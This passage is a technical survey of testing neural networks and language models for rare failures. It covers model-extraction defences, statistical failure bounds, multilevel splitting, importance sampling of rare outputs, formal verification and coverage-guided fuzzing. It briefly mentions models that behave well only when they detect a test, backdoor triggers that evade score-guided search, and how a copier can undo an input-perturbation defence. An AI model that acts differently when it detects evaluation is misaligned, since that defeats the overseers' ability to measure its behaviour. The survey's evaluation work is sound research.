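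Random errors in the answers are a weak defence if they average zero, because a copier can repeat the queries and average the results. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, proposed changing the inputs in a systematic way instead. For a model with one input and slope $\beta$, the service replaces $x$ with

$$x + \gamma(x + \lambda\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise with standard deviation 1, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are secret constants. The copier's estimate of the slope then tends to $(1 + \gamma)\beta$, however many queries it uses. If $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the estimate is 2.2. The random part of the answers has a standard deviation of $\beta\gamma\lambda$, which is 0.1 if $\lambda = 0.5$. A copier who knows $\lambda$ can divide 0.1 by 0.5 and subtract the result from 2.2 to recover the true slope of 2.

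The defence also makes the service less accurate for honest customers, and Grana demonstrated it only for linear and logistic regression. It hides the true weights but does not stop someone from imitating the altered service, since a model with slope 2.2 reproduces that service's average answers exactly.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict between protection and usefulness as a central problem for defences in general. It covers methods such as altering answers, monitoring queries and adding watermarks, which are hidden marks that can help an owner identify a copy. It also reports that researchers have achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. Researchers do not yet have a theory for working out how much of a model someone could extract under a given limit on queries and access, so an owner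 has no general way to calculate a safe number of answers.

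## Testing a classifier with random or guided inputs

A tester can draw random inputs and count the failures to estimate how often a classifier fails. A failure can be any output that a program can recognise as bad, such as a wrong label on an image whose correct label is known, a label that should never appear, or a numerical error. The estimate is reliable for inputs from the same source, but the classifier may fail far more often on inputs from another source.

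### What the count establishes

Suppose $k$ of $N$ independent draws fail. The estimated failure share is $\hat p = k/N$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

If 120 of 10,000 inputs fail, the estimate is 1.2% and the interval runs from about 1.0% to 1.4%. When failures are rare, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of failures, and hardly depends on the number of draws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an event with a probability of one in a billion. It occurs about four times in 4.3 billion draws, so the relative standard error is 48%.

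If no draw fails, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which is far too optimistic. The reasoning used earlier for ImageNet classes that received no noise images gives a better bound. It is the failure share $p$ at which the probability of $N$ clean draws, $(1-p)^N$, falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A million draws without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at 3 in a million, regardless of the number of pixels, layers or weights. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 in a million. If the developer repairs the fault, the next test needs new inputs, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

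A failure rate of 3 in a million can still be too high for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Bounding the failure probability at one in a billion would take 3 billion draws without a failure.

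### A clean test on unrealistic inputs

Suppose a bug makes a digit classifier crash on every image with a mean brightness below 0.3. Nearly all MNIST digits are that dark, so the classifier is useless. A tester sends it a million uniform random images and sees no crash, and sending more is unlikely to reveal one, because fewer than one in $10^{27}$ such images is dark enough.

The bound of 3 in a million is correct, but only for uniform noise. It can inform us about real use only if the inputs in use are similar enough to the test inputs. If no set of inputs is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the failure rate in the test. With $c = 10$, a million test inputs with no failures still give a useful bound of 30 in a million. For a digit classifier tested on uniform noise, $c$ would have to be around $10^{27}$ or more, so the bound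 would exceed 1.

Noise can also leave most of a classifier's labels untested. If an ImageNet network gives 99% of noise images the same label, only about 10,000 out of a million will get any of the other 999 labels.

One remedy is to test on a very broad source that gives at least a tiny probability to every input that could occur in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest this for finding a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Here $c$ would be enormous, so the tester would have to show that failures are extraordinarily rare on the broad source. Counting failures in a sample cannot show this, because the count would normally be zero whether their probability was $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

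### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input is to causing a failure, with failure at $s(x) \geq 0$. If failure means a wrong label, the score can be the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class.

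With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level $L_1$ that only the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Give each copy 1,000 small random changes, and undo any change that takes its score below the level. For uniform inputs, also undo any change that takes it outside the allowed range. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
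5. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat. When at least a tenth of the inputs fail, use zero as the last level and record the share that reach it.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that survived each level:

$$P(s \geq 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1}), \qquad L_0 = -\infty,\; L_K = 0$$

If six levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% of the last population fails, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$.

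The number of levels grows only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer. Estimating a probability of $10^{-12}$ takes about 12 levels, or some 120 million runs of the network. If the random changes mixed the copies perfectly, the relative error would be about 10%. Plain counting would need around $10^{14}$ draws for the same accuracy.

If failure is impossible, the levels keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. A reported zero means only that the estimated probability is below that minimum, which is weaker than a proof that no failure exists.

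They tested the method on a small, six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 conditions. Ten billion random draws missed eight of these, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain counting. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million weights, where it agreed with plain counting in the cases counting could handle.

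Splitting depends on a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a backdoored network reacts only to a complete trigger, an image with half the trigger may score no higher than one without it, in which case the score can't guide the search toward the complete trigger.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that always picks its most probable next token is a classifier with one class per token. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the label shares of rare tokens in three small transformers, with one, two and four layers and 48,262 possible tokens. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order. Wu and Hilton first used 4.3 billion draws to measure the target tokens' label shares, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could then use about 65,536 draws, usually too few for the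 model to pick a target token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the target more common than the original distribution $p$ does, then correct for the difference:

$$P_{x \sim p}(M(x) = t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ the target token. If $q$ makes every triggering text 10,000 times more likely and 1% of the draws then produce the target, each hit counts as 1/10,000 and the estimate is one in a million. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

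A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, takes each random text's activation vector just before the output layer and splits it into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The fourth method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit.

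The table shows the average loss of each method. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.70.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
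| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its lowest average loss is about the same as the loss from a tenfold overestimate. These losses also make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true shares of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester would not know those shares.

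Importance sampling has to find texts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random would give its probability. They therefore remain interested in methods that reason from the activations.

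Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations of the same three models. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering text and returned zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better in most comparisons that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, while quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, as they might be in a safety test. Splitting can reach activations that no text produces, so its result is an estimate under an assumed distribution of activations.

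Researchers can estimate some probabilities for untrained networks without drawing any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the known mean and covariance of Gaussian inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks higher-order measures of how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. The method gives an estimate for one particular network, whereas the theory of initial guessing bias averages over draws of the weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. The method may not work for trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on one another.

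Recent work also covers whole responses, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from it, and reweights them.

Liu and colleagues instead use a form of splitting that samples only from the original model. They pause a set of partial responses at intervals, group them by how likely each seems to end in the rare event, and give each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one seems likely to end in the rare event. After regrouping, four copies of that response have a weight of 1/32 each, and four responses drawn from the other seven have a weight of 7/32 each. Each group keeps its total weight, so a poor grouping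 makes the final estimate less precise but still correct on average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, they measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

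and estimate $C$ and $\beta$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ halves with each tenfold increase in $n$, and the forecast is 10% for 10,000 queries and 32% for 100,000. In tests with Claude models and requests for dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

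*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

### Measuring class regions with guarantees

Sampling estimates the fraction of the input space that a classifier assigns to a given class. For small networks, a program can compute this fraction exactly or prove upper and lower bounds on it.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an algorithm for counting exactly how many inputs make a network fail. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove whether a box of inputs contains any input with a stated property, to check the box for failing inputs and for passing ones. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. For instance, suppose an input can be any whole number from 0 to 7 and the network fails on 6 and 7. The first cut separates 0 to 3, which all pass, from 4 to 7, which are mixed.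 The second cut separates 4 and 5, which pass, from 6 and 7, which fail. Two of the eight inputs fail, so the violation rate is exactly 25%.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, because the algorithm has to keep cutting along the whole border between passing and failing. If each input has 128 possible values and the border runs diagonally, on the order of 128 small boxes lie along it with two inputs, and 270 million with five. Webb and colleagues wrote in 2018 that formal methods did not scale to image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, even for the simpler question of whether a failure exists.

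*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) instead estimates how many inputs have a given property. It handles binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, with inputs of hundreds of bits. It translates the network and the property into a logical formula that has one solution for each input with the property, then counts the solutions approximately. A standard method is to add random conditions that each keep about half the solutions. If about 50 solutions remain after 100 conditions, the total is about $50 \times 2^{100}$. Out of $2^{200}$ possible inputs, that is a share of about $4 \times 10^{-29}$, which is too small for random testing to detect in practice.

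The method guarantees that its estimate is probably close to the true count. It can also count the inputs on which two networks disagree, which would measure how closely one copies the other. The paper also proves that exact counting belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

Other researchers describe the set of all inputs that receive a given label, called the label's preimage. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) computes the preimage exactly for piecewise affine networks by working backwards from the output. If the condition on a layer's output $y = Wx + b$ is $Cy \leq d$, the condition on its input is $CWx \leq d - Cb$. A ReLU layer can split the set into a separate piece for each on-off pattern of its units, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The paper illustrates the method on a network with two inputs.

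Approximations avoid this growth by bounding the network's output above and below with straight lines. Suppose the classifier chooses class A when $\max(0, x) - 0.25 \geq 0$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true region is $x \geq 0.25$, or 37.5% of the range. On this range, $\max(0, x)$ lies between the lines $x$ and $(x+1)/2$. The lower line gives a lower bound of 37.5% on class A's share of the range. The upper line reaches 0.25 at $x = -0.5$, so it gives an upper bound of only 75%. Splitting the range at zero makes both bounds exact, because the ReLU is a straight line on each half.

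*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses volume to compare preimage approximations. The best approximation is the largest region that provably lies inside the preimage, or the smallest that provably contains it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents a later version of this approach.

The fraction of the input box's volume that a classifier assigns to a label equals the probability that a uniformly random input gets that label. Proving this fraction for the whole box therefore gives as little information about real images as a test on noise that finds no errors. Methods that prove volumes are more informative for a small box around a real image, or for inputs such as speed and distance, where most combinations can occur.

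### Neuron coverage and fuzzing

Software testers often measure how many lines of a program their tests run, since a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. Line coverage is of little use for neural networks, because nearly the same lines run for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

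DeepXplore also searches for new tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image that they all assign to class $c$, then uses gradients to increase

$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)_c - \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c + \lambda_2\, f_n(x)$$

where $F_i(x)_c$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of a unit that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others. If it does, at least one network must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The last term raises the coverage.

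Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. DeepXplore reports that the 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random test inputs covered nearly 100%. If each unit independently exceeded the threshold on half of all inputs, 25 inputs would miss one unit in 34 million, but if the rate were 1%, the same number of inputs would cover only 22% of units.

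*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several stricter measures. One divides each unit's range of activations on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts activations outside that range. It directly rewards unfamiliar inputs, and a tester could raise it just by multiplying images by a large number.

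Coverage-guided fuzzing changes inputs at random and keeps those that increase coverage. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, picks an input from a collection, changes it at random and runs the network. If the new activations are far from all earlier ones, the changed input joins the collection. In one experiment, they gave an MNIST classifier a deliberately fragile loss calculation that could produce numerical errors. TensorFuzz found inputs that triggered these errors, while a random search without guidance found none. This shows that guidance helped find a rare numerical fault, but not that it would help find wrong labels on realistic images. TensorFuzz also found small changes to digits that made a network and its lower-precision version give different labels.

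### Coverage, faults and valid inputs

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They added a term that increases coverage to existing methods for generating adversarial examples. Higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, less natural images and a less even spread of predicted labels. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion.

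The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage in software may be flawed. A line of code often handles a particular case, but a single unit contributes to many decisions, and a wrong label usually depends on a combination of activations. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* notes that unusual behaviour can remain after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

Guided testing can also produce inputs that the classifier isn't meant to handle. In 2021, Dola and colleagues checked the output of three test generators using a generative model trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. All three generators produced many images that the model flagged as invalid, and these images inflated the coverage figures. They then used the generative model to restrict the search to valid images.

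The proportion of invalid tests depends on the generator and on who judges them. Riccio and Tonella (2023) asked 220 people to assess images from five generators and found that 84% were valid. But valid images did not always keep their intended labels. A generator may turn a 4 into a clear 9 and then count the classifier's answer of "9" as a mistake. Automatic checks agreed with the human judgements 78% of the time and did worse on more complex images. These checks are out-of-distribution detectors, so they probably share the weaknesses of other such detectors.

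An invalid image can reveal a real problem. A crash on static matters if a broken camera can send static to the classifier, and a numerical error is a fault whatever the image shows. A confident label on a meaningless image is harder to call a fault, because no label would be correct.

### Frequency, existence and worst case

The right test depends on whether the user wants to know how often the classifier fails, whether it can fail at all, or how badly it can fail within some set of inputs.

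| Question | Suitable method | What it means if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Random draws from realistic inputs | The share is below about $3/N$, with 95% confidence |
| How often, if failures are very rare? | Splitting or importance sampling | The share is probably tiny, unless the method missed the failing region |
| Does a failing input exist? | Gradient search or fuzzing | The search failed, but such an input may exist |
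| Can any input in this set fail? | Formal verification | No input in the set fails, if the verifier finishes with a proof |

Random and guided tests can give very different results for the same network. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained with CEDA gave low-confidence predictions on random smoothed noise, but a guided search could still find noise that it classified with high confidence.

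When inputs arise by chance, the relevant measure is usually how often the network fails. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case guarantees are too strict for practical networks. They propose requiring only that a network be robust with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ on realistic inputs. Their method first computes a region that contains every robustness violation, then uses importance sampling to estimate how likely violations are.

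An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so a tiny failure share offers little protection. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their splitting method may miss failures an attacker could find, because the probability of those failures may be below the chosen minimum. They also compared splitting with a verification method on digit images with small changes. Verification proves that some images are safe but leaves others undecided, so it gives a lower limit on the share of safe images. Splitting gives an upper limit, because it may find no failures for an image that has some. The verification method ran out of memory when the allowed change per pixel rose from 0.1 to 0.2, even on a small convolutional network, while splitting still worked at 0.3.
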